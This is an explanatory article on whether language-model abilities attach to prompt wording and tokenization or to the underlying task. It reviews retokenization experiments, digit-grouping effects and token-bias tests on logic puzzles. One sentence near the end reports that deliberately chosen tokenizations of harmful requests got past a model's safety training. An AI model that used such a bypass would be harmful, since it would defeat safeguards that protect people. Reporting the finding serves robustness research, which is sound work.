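# Token-bound capabilities in language models: do abilities attach to the words of a prompt or to the task?

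## What the token-bound hypothesis claims

A large language model is a program that computes which words are likely to follow the text it receives. The phrasing of a question affects how well the model answers it. According to the token-bound hypothesis, which is one explanation of this effect, some of a model's abilities attach to particular words, or to the smaller units into which software splits words, so an ability can disappear when someone phrases the same request differently. On the rival task-bound view, the ability attaches to the task, and the wording only affects how reliably the model uses it.

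Terra Blevins, then a doctoral student at the University of Washington, gave an early example in The Gradient's *What Do LLMs Know About Linguistics?*. BLOOM-176B, an older open model, was asked to translate the French sentence "Je te verrai demain." into English. Small changes to the phrasing and format of the request, which a human reader would take to mean the same thing, turned a correct translation into an incorrect one. The correct answer is hard to explain unless the model knew some French, but the incorrect one has several possible explanations. The model's French may have depended on the words of the request, or the model may have had the ability in both cases but one request failed to elicit it. The cause may also have been something else, such as bad luck on a single run.

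### The basic terms

Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. The prompt is everything before the model's reply: the question, any instructions and any worked examples. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that prompts with examples are called "few-shot" and prompts without them "zero-shot".

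A task is the problem to be solved, regardless of the words used to state it. *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) shows that the same characters can stand for different tasks, using the prompt "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =". A language model continues it with 12, because the two examples define an altered addition that adds an extra 1. On its own, "8 + 3 =" calls for 11. The token-bound hypothesis concerns the opposite case, in which the same task is written in different characters.

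A base model is trained only to continue text. An instruction-tuned model is a base model trained further to answer requests, so users usually don't need to give it examples of what they want. A reasoning model is trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers, often through reinforcement learning that rewards replies ending in the right answer.

A base model can perform about as well as a reasoning model if its reply starts with the right tokens. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first tokens of the reply and let a base model, Olmo-3-7B, write the rest. One problem asked how many students attend a school if the 834 who take music make up two-thirds of it. The model gave a short answer when the reply began with "Answer", but deliberated when it began with a full stop, a blank line and the word "Okay". On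 MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the "Okay" opening raised the share of correct replies from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The question and the model's weights stayed the same. The experiment changed the start of the reply rather than the wording of the prompt, but it shows that a few tokens can strongly affect whether a model displays an ability.

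### Three versions of the hypothesis

"The ability depends on the wording" can mean several things, which lead to different predictions. Let $s(t, w, z)$ be the probability that a model answers task $t$ correctly when it receives wording $w$ as the token sequence $z$. Normally $w$ determines $z$, since a tokenizer has one canonical way of splitting a given text. But several token sequences can spell the same text, as *Say Anything but This* (2026) stresses, so an experimenter can change $z$ without changing $w$.

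In the **literal** version, the ability depends on specific tokens. If the same text is split into different tokens, the model should do no better than chance on the same task. Most rewordings should also destroy the ability, since new words bring new tokens. But rewording changes the words as well as the tokens, so a failure after rewording doesn't support the literal version in particular. Testing that version requires splitting the same text differently.

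In the **lexical** version, the ability depends on certain words, regardless of how the tokenizer splits them. Splitting those words differently should do little harm, but replacing them with equivalent words should reduce success to chance. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues cite older experiments that fit this pattern. GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved 35.6% of planning problems about stacking coloured blocks, but its zero-shot score was 0% when terms like "blue block" were consistently replaced with unrelated words. The 35.6% came from a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, so the difference in scores may not be due to vocabulary alone, and neither score is strong evidence about current systems.

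In the **graded** version, the ability belongs to the task, and the wording changes how often the model calls it up. With the usual tokenization, one can write this as

$$s(t, w) = e(t, w)\,a(t) + \bigl(1 - e(t, w)\bigr)\,g(t)$$

where $a(t)$ is the success rate when the model takes up the task, $e(t, w)$ is the probability that this wording leads it to do so, and $g(t)$ is the success rate when it does something else, such as guess. The wording enters only through $e$. Scores should therefore move up and down between $g$ and $a$ as the wording varies, and good wordings with quite different vocabulary should reach the same ceiling. If every wording that preserves the task gave $e = 1$, the ability would be task-bound without qualification.

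Repeated attempts also help to tell the versions of the hypothesis apart. If a model succeeds one time in ten with a poor wording, twenty independent runs will contain at least one correct answer with probability $1 - 0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. If the wording has cut the model off from the ability altogether, it will do no better over twenty runs than it would by guessing. This test works best where guesses are rarely correct, as with open-ended numerical answers. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) similarly separates tasks on which a correct answer has practically zero probability from tasks on which the success rate clears a set threshold, so that a lucky guess is not counted as a stable ability.

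The experiment with "Okay" fits the graded version well. Wang and colleagues split the probability of a reply into two factors, the probability of its opening and the probability of the rest given that opening. The word "Okay" alone, without the full stop and blank line, brought the base model to 74.9% on MATH-500, but it ranked on average 542nd in probability as the first token of a reply. In the terms above, $a$ was high and $e$ was low. More than one opening worked, which counts against a strict lexical reading. However, some openings produced very long replies and scored below the model's unaided level.

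In the extreme case where $e$ is zero for every wording but one, the graded and lexical versions predict the same scores, so testing with prompts alone cannot distinguish them.

### Capability and performance

All this draws on the linguist Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence (the underlying knowledge that explains what someone can do) and performance (what they do on an occasion). *Representation in large language models* (2025) repeats a complaint that evaluators of models often ignore this distinction and treat a good score as sufficient for competence and a bad one as proof of its absence. Both inferences can be wrong. People who are tired or distracted sometimes fail at things they can do, and *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) lists counterparts for language models, such as limits on computation and extra demands that a test adds to the task. By this argument, an isolated failure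 rarely rules out an ability.

This excuse needs limits, though, or it could cover every failure. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024), proposes that a model has an ability if there are some background conditions under which it would reliably succeed when it "tries". Background conditions include the prompt template, the tokenizer and the procedure for picking each output token. A model "tries" to do a task when the best explanation of its output is that it is working on the task, which doesn't imply that it has a mind.

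They propose a behavioural test for this, in which the output should change when a detail that matters to the task changes, and stay the same when any other detail does. For example, a model that is adding 23 + 34 should change its answer from 57 to 58 when the 23 becomes a 24, and should still answer 57 when asked for "the sum of" 23 and 34. A model instructed to answer 57 to every question also gets 23 + 34 right, but only by coincidence, because its answer does not change with the numbers.

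Harding and Sharadin's account gives conflicting answers about whether a model has an ability that only one wording elicits, because it treats wording in two ways. As a background condition, the wording is the evaluator's to choose, and one that works is enough. As an irrelevant detail, it should make no difference. The sensible course is to ask which words have to stay fixed. If a model needs one particular opening phrase but can then solve problems with new numbers, names and stories, it has the ability, even though only prompts with that phrase elicit it. Olmo-3-7B seems to fit this case, since the same two opening tokens raised its scores on five benchmarks in mathematics and programming. If the words of the problem itself have to stay the same, memory of a familiar text explains the success equally well, and it would be rash to say the model has an ability to do the task.

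*The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines capability by average rather than best-case performance. A capability is present only if average performance over a range of questions and prompts stays above a baseline and survives minor changes of wording. It is "latent" if prompting or steering can still bring it out, and "absent" if it needs further training. This definition suits someone who relies on a model day to day, but for a harmful ability, as Harding and Sharadin note, a single situation in which the model succeeds may be cause for concern. Requiring robustness to rewording also rules out token-bound capabilities by definition, so the hypothesis is only worth testing in the best-case sense.

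"Token-bound" is a descriptive label, not an established term. Researchers mostly write of token bias, prompt sensitivity or brittleness. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) classes token bias as a form of "surface sensitivity", meaning shifts in performance after changes of form that should not affect the answer. Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, define it as the difference in a model's behaviour between problems in familiar formulations and problems of the same structure in new ones. The token-bound hypothesis is a claim about the cause of the behaviour these terms describe. A model can show plenty of token bias even if the graded version is true.

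### Other reasons why a score may change

These claims are hard to test mainly because a score can change for reasons unrelated to words or abilities.

**The task may have changed.** Avena and colleagues disguised well-known probability puzzles to see whether models still solved them. In one of these, the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, the host opens another that hides no prize, and the contestant does better to switch. In the disguised version, two doors hide sheep and one hides a car, and the contestant wants a particular "golden" sheep that the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host opens one of the other doors, chosen at random from those hiding a sheep, and reveals the ordinary sheep. If the contestant first chose the golden sheep (probability 1/3), the host had to reveal the ordinary one. If the contestant chose the car (also 1/3), the host would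 reveal the ordinary sheep only half the time. If the contestant chose the ordinary sheep, the host could not have revealed it. The odds are therefore 1/3 to 1/6, or two to one, in favour of staying. Several models answered "switch", which is good evidence that they followed the familiar puzzle. But because the disguise changed the correct answer, their error is not evidence about how models handle rewording that preserves a puzzle's meaning.

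Changing a puzzle can alter its difficulty even when its form stays recognisable. Avena and colleagues left their variant of the two-envelope paradox out of the comparison because the changes called for a different amount of effort. Even a few words around a question can matter. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* replaces "Is it true that" with "Does it follow that", and a strict reader might hold that the first asks about the world and the second about an argument. Asking a model directly for a judgment about language may also add a task. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) uses this to explain why, in smaller models, such questions reveal less than the probabilities that the models assign to sentences. A prompt may also leave out too much. Mguni, Ma and Wang (2026), in *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned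 Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers*, argue that language carries limited information, so distinct tasks can become indistinguishable to the model. When that happens, a failure does not show that the model lacks the ability.

**The runs may differ by chance.** A model normally draws each token at random from a set of probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. For this reason, Avena and colleagues gave every model each problem four times. The choice of test items also adds noise. *PersistBench* (2026), a benchmark on long-term memory in language models, compares failure rates on 50 items before and after paraphrase. The rate of one kind of error went from 36% to 34% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 68% to 76% for Gemini 3 Pro. The larger change is a net difference of four items. If eight results flipped, six in one direction and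 two in the other, chance alone would give a split at least that uneven about 29% of the time.

**Rewording a prompt may affect how the answer is scored.** A new phrasing can lead a model to format its answer differently, and a marking program that expects a fixed format may then count a correct answer as wrong. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists answer parsing, unstable generation and ambiguous wording among the reasons why a single failed item is not yet a diagnosis.

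## The same text cut into different tokens

An experimenter can avoid most of these problems by keeping every character of a prompt and changing only the token sequence, so that the question, the information in it and the correct answer stay the same. This is also the right test of the literal version. Jain, Day and Can (2026) call the change "retokenization" in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*.

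### How a tokenizer splits text

Most language models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds a vocabulary of tokens by joining characters that often occur together. It starts with single bytes, which correspond to single characters in plain English text. It then counts each pair of adjacent tokens in a large body of text, adds the most frequent pair to the vocabulary as a new token, and replaces that pair with the new token throughout the text. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a preset size.

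Suppose the text consists of "cat" ten times, "hat" five times and "car" three times. The most frequent pair is "a" and "t", with 15 occurrences, so the first new token is "at". The next merges are "c" with "at" (ten occurrences), which gives "cat", and "h" with "at" (five), which gives "hat". If the procedure stops there, the vocabulary holds five single letters and three longer tokens. To split a new text, the tokenizer starts from single characters and applies the same merges in the same order. The word "chat", which was not in the original text, becomes "c" and "hat".

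Applying the merges in their fixed order produces the canonical tokenization, but the vocabulary allows others. The word "cat" can also be split into "c" and "at", or into three single letters, but not into "ca" and "t", because "ca" is not a token. These alternatives are called non-canonical tokenizations, and their number grows exponentially with the length of the text. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) report an average of roughly $10^{64}$ per Bengali sentence with the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3.

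Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Broken Tokens?*, tested models with two kinds of non-canonical tokenization. In the random kind, a program replaces each canonical token with a sequence chosen uniformly from all those that spell it. The program builds the sequence one token at a time, weighting each choice by the number of ways to finish the word. In the example above, "cat" has three spellings (the whole token, "c" and "at", or three letters), and two begin with "c". The program therefore keeps the whole token with probability 1/3 and starts with "c" with probability 2/3. After "c" it picks "at" or "a" with equal probability, so each spelling has probability 1/3. In the character-level kind, every character becomes its own token, which is the finest split English text normally allows.

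### How much of the score survives

Zheng and colleagues tested both kinds on three instruction-tuned models with seven or eight billion parameters, using 20 benchmarks (11 of them multiple choice) and no further training. The table shows average retention, which is the score under the new tokenization as a percentage of the canonical score. It also shows accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a benchmark of school science questions with four options.

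| Model | Retention, random | Retention, character-level | ARC-Challenge, canonical | ARC-Challenge, random | ARC-Challenge, character-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 93.4% | 90.8% | 86.4% | 84.6% | 83.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% | 62.1% | 53.8% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.1% | 62.0% | 77.0% | 39.6% | 32.4% |

Some losses were much larger than the averages. OLMo-2 lost 37.4 points on ARC-Challenge under random tokenization. In HellaSwag, a model picks the most natural continuation of a passage from four options. OLMo-2's score there fell from 68.0% to 28.2% with character-level tokenization, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

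Retention also makes losses look smaller than they are, because a model that only guesses still keeps part of its score. OLMo-2 kept 51% of its ARC-Challenge score under random tokenization, but only 28% of its margin above guessing (14.6 points out of 52). Qwen-2.5 kept 97% of its margin. On Winogrande, a two-option test where guessing would score about 50%, Qwen-2.5 scored 46% with canonical tokens, so its retention there means very little.

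Tests with open-ended answers largely avoid this problem. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo-2 solved 73.9% with canonical tokens, 50.8% with random ones and 38.1% at character level. The drop is severe, but a model that had lost the ability entirely would have scored close to zero. The literal version therefore fails even for OLMo-2, the weakest of the three models, although some of its multiple-choice scores come close to what that version predicts.

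All three models kept more of their score on short-answer tests than on multiple-choice ones. Zheng and colleagues suggest this is because the models write their replies in canonical tokens, so they have more and more normal text to continue from as a reply gets longer. The multiple-choice prompts asked for the answer alone. However, the research agenda *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* reports preliminary experiments in which each non-canonical token raised the odds that the next word would also be non-canonical by a factor of 1.9 to 3.2, so unusual tokens in a prompt can carry over into the reply.

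Finer splits generally lowered performance more. Zheng and colleagues produced intermediate splits by making the tokenizer skip each merge with a set probability, and average retention fell as the token sequence grew longer. A light split leaves many of the usual tokens intact, so this gradual decline is not by itself evidence against the literal version. The character-level scores are better evidence because the text of the question then contains no token longer than one character.

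### Tasks that depend on where the splits fall

On some tasks, a non-canonical tokenization works better than the canonical one. Zheng and colleagues built four such tasks and tested Llama-3.1-8B on them. When they grouped digits in threes from the right, its accuracy at adding and subtracting 10-digit numbers rose from 36.5% to 70.2%. Character-level tokens improved its accuracy on the other three tasks. It rose from 66.5% to 73.5% at counting how often a letter appears in a word, from 49.7% to 57.4% at finding words to fit an acronym, and from 68.6% to 82.9% at choosing the right description of a piece of code.

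The arithmetic result has a fairly clear explanation. Llama's tokenizer groups digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000 and 0, whereas people group them from the right. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, give the example 8302080 + 3529456 = 11831536. Grouped from the left, the sum looks like this:

- 830 | 208 | 0
- 352 | 945 | 6
- 118 | 315 | 36

The last token of each number being added holds only the units, but the last token of the answer holds the tens and the units. None of the tokens in the answer is the sum of the two tokens above it. Grouped from the right, they all are:

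- 8 | 302 | 080
- 3 | 529 | 456
- 11 | 831 | 536

Singh and Strouse studied this effect in the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. OpenAI's interface accepted only text, so they used commas to force the grouping. Accuracy on adding seven- to nine-digit numbers rose from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4.

However, commas change the text and add tokens, and the extra tokens might give the model more steps to compute. Singh and Strouse therefore ran controls on GPT-3.5. Spaces, full stops, dollar signs and hash signs worked about as well as commas when they marked groups from the right. Separators that marked groups from the left did not help, and neither did extra spaces around the plus and equals signs. The improvement therefore seems to come from the grouping itself.

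The errors fit this explanation too. When the answer had more digits than either of the numbers being added, GPT-3.5's accuracy with left-hand grouping was 8.25%. In nearly all the wrong answers, the first three digits were right and the fourth, where the second token begins, was wrong. The number of carries made little difference. When worked examples showed GPT-3.5 how to rewrite the numbers in right-hand groups before adding them, it did nearly as well as when the numbers arrived in that form. The model could therefore add numbers that arrived in left-hand groups, but it had to regroup them first to do so reliably.

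Letter counting depends on tokens for a different reason. A model receives each token as an entry in a vocabulary, so the input does not contain the letters of a word that forms one token. To count them, the model must have learned how the token is spelled. Character-level tokens supply the letters directly, though Llama's score of 66.5% with canonical tokens suggests that it had already learned a good deal of spelling. Character-level tokens do not help with every task that involves letters. On CUTE, a benchmark that asks for changes to letters, words and sentences, the same model scored 15.3 points lower with character-level tokens.

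These gains count against the literal version, because the models did better with token sequences unlike those in their training. They also show that token boundaries can make a task easier or harder even when the text stays the same.

### Why base models produce garbled text

The results so far come from instruction-tuned models, and base models respond to non-canonical tokens quite differently. Zheng and colleagues gave requests split into single-character tokens to models from two families at successive stages of training, and measured what share of the words in each reply were on a list of 10,000 common English words. The highest share for a base model was 0.317. One reply to a request that mentioned hosting guests was garbled but on topic. It began "I aam glade tio hear" and continued in the same spelling about guests in the home. Most of the improvement came with the first stage of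 instruction tuning, in which a model learns from examples of requests and replies.

Zheng and colleagues propose that both base and instruction-tuned models recognise the words but treat the unusual tokens as if they were misspellings. A base model continues a text in the same style, so it produces misspellings itself, but an instruction-tuned model has learned to reply fluently however the request is written.

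Two tests on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B support this. In one, the models had to repeat a word given in character-level tokens and correct any typos. The base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-tuned model 92.0%. In the other, the models were given a misspelled word in canonical tokens and a correctly spelled word in character-level tokens, and had to identify the misspelled one. The base model scored 48.2% and the instruction-tuned model 55.8%, where guessing would give 50%. With 500 words, 55.8% is a little higher than chance would usually produce, so the instruction-tuned model may have had a slight ability to tell the two apart.

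To find out which part of the training mattered, the same researchers trained a small base model, Llama-3.2-1B, on requests and replies, changing the procedure one step at a time. The standard procedure gave a spelling score of 0.786. The model remained robust when it also learned to predict the requests, and when plain "Question" and "Answer" labels replaced the usual chat markers. When nothing separated the request from the reply, the score fell to 0.0698. When the markers stayed but the "request" was just the first part of the reply, the score was 0.181. The training therefore seems to work only if the model learns to answer a separate message, with a clear boundary between the two. This evidence comes from one small model, so it may not show the role of training in general.

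The word-repetition test matters most for the token-bound hypothesis. The base model could identify nearly all the words, which suggests that its garbled replies are a failure of performance rather than ability.

### How far models treat different tokenizations alike

If the way a text is split into tokens had no effect on a model, two token sequences for the same text would produce the same internal activity and the same answer. Jain and colleagues found that models learn this symmetry only partly.

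In one experiment, researchers gave OLMo-2-7B a passage in non-canonical tokens, followed by the same passage in canonical tokens, and told it that the two were identical. They measured how well the model predicted the second copy using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. The experiment covered 50 passages with 20 retokenizations each. Without the first copy, average surprisal was about 2.5 nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token, a typical probability of 8%. With it, average surprisal fell to about 0.06 nats, a typical probability of 94%, so the model had evidently recovered almost all of the content from the unusual tokens. This benefit grew over the course of the model's original training.

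The model's internal activity was similar but not identical for the two tokenizations. Jain and colleagues compared the activity at the last token of programming prompts and found that the average difference shrank over training in every layer they examined except the last, where it grew. The last layer differs from the one before it only by a rescaling step, so that growth may have little to do with how the model interprets the prompt.

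They also tested whether these differences affect the answers. For each problem they made 150 retokenized prompts, with between a fifth and all of the tokens open to splitting, and had the model choose the most probable token at every step. They estimated how often at least one prompt out of $k$ would lead to a correct answer. For comparison, they sampled repeated replies to the canonical prompt. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and on two versions of GSM8K, these replies solved more problems for the same $k$.

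Retokenized prompts solved a few HumanEval problems that the canonical prompt did not. On five problems, only 20 of 1,280 retokenizations led to a working program. Starting from those 20, Jain and colleagues merged tokens one at a time, kept each merge that still gave a working program, and found another 459 successful tokenizations without reaching the canonical one. This is the closest these experiments come to showing an ability that only certain tokens bring out. But the initial successes were rare, and all 459 additions came from three of the problems. The problems were probably at the limit of what the model could do, so a small change in tokenization was sometimes enough to produce a correct program.

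Jain and colleagues compared retokenization with typos, which they made by doubling letters or replacing them with neighbouring ones on the keyboard. Prompts with typos led to more solved HumanEval problems than retokenized prompts did, but fewer than sampling repeated replies to the canonical prompt. The advantage over retokenization is surprising because only typos damage the text. Jain and colleagues suggest that changing the wording leads to more varied attempts. Alternatively, retokenization may have done more harm, since the typos affected only the plain-language description inside each piece of code and the paper mentions no such limit for retokenization.

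### Languages other than English

English is a favourable case, because tokenizers give many English words their own token. Ghosh and Jyothi tested three instruction-tuned models on six tasks in 27 languages, with five random tokenizations of each prompt. On average, Llama-3.1-8B lost 23.8% of its score with canonical tokenization when prompts were tokenized randomly, and 41.0% when they were split into characters. Qwen3-8B lost 11.4% and 16.1%, and Gemma-3-12B lost 9.9% and 20.9%. The same Llama model lost only about 12% under random tokenization in Zheng and colleagues' mostly English tests, but the tasks were different.

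Ghosh and Jyothi link the differences between languages to fragmentation, the average number of tokens per word, but their evidence is uneven. Within English and Chinese, questions whose canonical tokenization was already more fragmented were more likely to fail after retokenization, but this relationship was much weaker in Basque and Italian. Some languages also look robust because their text is already split into small tokens. Qwen3's canonical tokenization of Telugu is close to character level, and its accuracy on Telugu science questions barely changed (42.7% with canonical tokens, 41.0% with random ones and 42.0% at character level).

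Non-canonical tokenizations are usually longer, and the extra length alone might explain the losses. To check this, Ghosh and Jyothi repeated the science test with tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. The loss nearly vanished in English (88.0% to 87.9%) but remained in Arabic (78.3% to 73.0%) and Hungarian (78.9% to 71.1%). Token boundaries therefore matter in at least some languages, even when length barely changes.

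Larger models were somewhat less affected. The relative loss on multilingual mathematics problems was 21.1% for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and 16.2% with 14 billion, while the score under canonical tokenization stayed at about 45%. Further training on varied tokenizations of English questions helped less than Ghosh and Jyothi suggest when they describe it as an effective remedy. The best recipe raised accuracy across languages under every kind of tokenization, but the relative loss under random tokenization was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after.

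### What remains of the literal version

The literal version is wrong as a general claim about what models can do. Models answer questions, solve mathematics problems and write programs from token sequences that did not appear in their training, and on a few tasks they do better with these than with familiar sequences. The losses in performance fit the graded version better, since they vary with the model, the language and how finely the text is split, and performance seldom falls to the level of guessing.

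Some behaviour may still be closely tied to tokens. Ghosh and Jyothi describe earlier work in which deliberately chosen tokenizations of harmful English requests got past a model's safety training, although the text was unchanged. A model's tendency to refuse may thus be more fragile than its understanding of the request. It is also unclear how far any of this applies to the most capable systems. Users of closed models cannot choose the tokens, and *Weird Re-Tokenization, Symmetries and Compression* notes that its authors know of no evidence on whether frontier models are sensitive in the same way.

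These results do not affect the lexical version, and research on how models process single characters helps explain why. In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave three models questions in character-level tokens and looked for traces of the canonical tokens in the models' internal activity. At each layer, they listed the five vocabulary entries that best matched the activity at each character. In the best layer, these lists contained 51.1% to 96.8% of the canonical tokens, depending on the model and benchmark.

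Yang and colleagues then subtracted the part of the activity corresponding to each canonical token. Accuracy fell sharply when they started in the early layers, but hardly changed when they started in later ones. The models apparently rebuild words from the letters early on and use those words afterwards. However, how many tokens a model recovers doesn't predict how robust it is. Llama-3.2-3B recovered 56% to 71% of the tokens and lost 31 to 36 points at character level, while Qwen2.5-7B recovered 51% to 55% and lost only 2 to 9.

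If a model rebuilds "blue block" from its letters before solving a planning problem, retokenizing the problem barely changes the information available to the later layers. The model could then keep its full score under every tokenization and still fail when someone replaces "blue block" with an unrelated term.

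## Replacing familiar names, numbers and puzzle words

The lexical version of the hypothesis predicts that a model will fail when the important words of a problem are replaced with equivalent ones. Researchers test this by changing a problem's names, numbers or key terms while keeping its logic the same. In *A Peek into Token Bias*, Jiang, Xie and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a statistical test. They define a model as token-biased if systematically changing a problem's wording, but not its logic, shifts the model's answers in a predictable direction.

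### Matched pairs and McNemar's test

The model answers every problem twice, once in its original form and once with some words replaced. Each pair of answers falls into one of four groups:

| | Altered version correct | Altered version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Original correct** | $n_{11}$ | $n_{12}$ |
| **Original wrong** | $n_{21}$ | $n_{22}$ |

Only $n_{12}$ and $n_{21}$ matter for the comparison, because in the other two groups the result was the same both times. If the wording has no systematic effect, a pair with one right and one wrong answer is equally likely to fall into either group. With $n^* = n_{12} + n_{21}$ such pairs, $n_{21}$ behaves like the number of heads in $n^*$ coin tosses, which has a mean of $n^*/2$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{n^*}/2$. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives McNemar's statistic:

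$$z = \frac{n_{21} - n_{12}}{\sqrt{n_{12} + n_{21}}}$$

Suppose a model answers 500 pairs of problems, solving 60 only in the original form and 30 only in the altered form. Its accuracy falls by 30/500, or 6 percentage points, and $z = -30/\sqrt{90}$, or about −3.2. A fall this large would occur by chance less than once in a thousand experiments.

The statistic measures how sure one can be of a shift, not how large the shift is. With 5,000 pairs in the same proportions, accuracy would still fall by 6 points, but $z$ would be −10. The statistic also misses changes that cancel out. If 45 problems flip from right to wrong and 45 from wrong to right, $z$ is zero, although the result changed on 90 of the 500 problems. The model shows no token bias by this test but may still be very sensitive to its prompts. To find out, one would have to run the same prompt twice and count how many results flip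 anyway.

### Substitutions in logic puzzles

Jiang and colleagues tested nine models current in 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B and Mistral Large. Many of the test problems involve the conjunction fallacy, the error of judging two events together to be more probable than one of them alone. In the best-known example, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about discrimination. They asked whether she is more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

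Other problems were invalid syllogisms, such as "All roses are flowers. Some flowers fade quickly. Therefore some roses fade quickly." The conclusion doesn't follow, because the flowers that fade quickly may not include any roses.

Each test in the table covers one model with one style of prompt. The styles differ in whether they include worked examples and whether they ask for step-by-step reasoning. The last column gives the number of statistically significant shifts in the predicted direction, after a correction for running many tests.

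| Change | Pairs per test | Significant shifts |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant second event replaces a tempting one | 400 | 51 of 54 |
| "Bob" replaces "Linda" in the worked example | 500 | 16 of 18 |
| An ordinary name replaces a celebrity's | 100 | 19 of 54 |
| Other words replace "all" and "some" | 200 | 23 of 54 |

Mistral Large solved 286 of the 500 problems only after the Linda example and 18 only after the Bob example, a net loss of 54 percentage points from switching to Bob. This is weaker evidence for the lexical version than it looks, because the Bob example changes more than the name. It has a different biography, about an environmentalist who may work for a renewable energy company, and it lists the longer option first instead of second, which moves the correct choice from first place to second. A model that copies the position of the answer in the example, or simply prefers one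 answer letter, could produce the same pattern. There were also exceptions, such as GPT-4o without step-by-step reasoning, which did about equally well after either example (14 problems solved only after Linda, 18 only after Bob).

Jiang and colleagues predicted that models would do better if an ordinary name replaced a celebrity's. One problem asked whether Taylor Swift's first show on a new tour is more likely to flop, or to flop before she sells over a million tickets for the whole tour. Learned associations with Swift should make a model more likely to wrongly choose the second option than if the singer is called Lauren. The shift was significant in only 19 of the 54 cases in their table, although they write that they reject the null hypothesis in every case. Accuracy rose with the ordinary name in 47 of the 54, so the effect is probably real but too small for 100 pairs to detect reliably.

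The results for "all" and "some" are more mixed. The altered syllogisms dropped "all" and replaced "some" with phrases such as "a subset of". Mistral Large, given no worked examples, lost 48 problems out of 200 and gained none, and Claude 3 Opus did significantly worse with every style of prompt. Neither Llama 3 model did significantly worse. Claude 3 Sonnet improved, and with step-by-step reasoning it gained 20 problems and lost one. The statistical test could detect only a fall, so this improvement was recorded as no effect. "A subset" is also not a perfect synonym for "some". In mathematics the empty set is a subset of every set, so a pedantic reader could accept the new conclusion about roses.

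The cleanest substitution changes the animal in the puzzle of how many races it takes to find the fastest three of 25 horses if only five can run at a time. The kind of animal doesn't affect the answer, but GPT-4 and Claude solved the puzzle significantly less often when other animals, such as bunnies, replaced the horses. Jiang and colleagues show this result only in a chart. Their wording of the puzzle is also inconsistent, with one sentence asking for the fastest three and another for the top five. A model that recognises the famous version can guess what the question means, so the familiar word may have helped with an unclear question rather than with the reasoning.

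Two other results fit the graded version better. Without worked examples, GPT-4o solved 360 of the 400 conjunction problems only after an irrelevant event had replaced the tempting one. It therefore solved at most 40 of the originals, or 10%, where guessing between two options would give about 50%, so it was consistently choosing the tempting option. With three worked examples, its accuracy was close to 100% and only one pair gave different results, so GPT-4o could avoid the fallacy but rarely did when given the question alone.

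Hints had a similar effect. Of 800 problems, Llama 3 70B answered 518 correctly that it had previously got wrong when it was told that the question was a "Linda Problem" about the conjunction fallacy, while 17 of its correct answers became wrong. Jiang and colleagues treat this reliance on hints as a weakness in reasoning. But the hint named the fallacy without explaining it, so the model must already have known how to answer such questions. It may have known only a rule of thumb, such as choosing the shorter option.

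### Why familiar text might help

If familiar words do help, it is probably because language models learn by predicting the next word of existing text. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argued that models should therefore do better when the task, the answer or the question is common in that text, even if a fixed procedure determines the answer. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks.

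One task was to decode shift ciphers, which move each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The prompt stated the shift and gave an example. GPT-4 decoded 82% of messages with a shift of 1 and 76% with a shift of 3, but only 2% with a shift of 2. It decoded at least half with a shift of 13 and less than 3% with any other shift. Writers often use a shift of 1 to explain these ciphers, Julius Caesar used 3, and 13 is a convention on internet forums. A model that counted letters should find 2 no harder than 3. GPT-4's wrong answers were often fluent sentences that had little to do with the message. With a shift of 12, "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" came out as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

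GPT-4 showed similar gaps on other tasks. It formed acronyms from the first letters of words with 76% accuracy and from the second letters with 3%. It was right 33% of the time when multiplying a number by 9/5 and adding 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but never when using 7/5 and 31. GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 single-token words correctly, so tokenization doesn't explain its problems with letters.

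These comparisons change the task rather than its wording, because a shift of 2 requires a different answer from a shift of 3. They show that an ability can be narrower than it looks, but they don't directly test whether it attaches to the words of a prompt. Other experiments kept the task fixed and changed the material. GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was an ordinary sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words. When reversing the order of words, it was correct 97% and 53% of the time, respectively.

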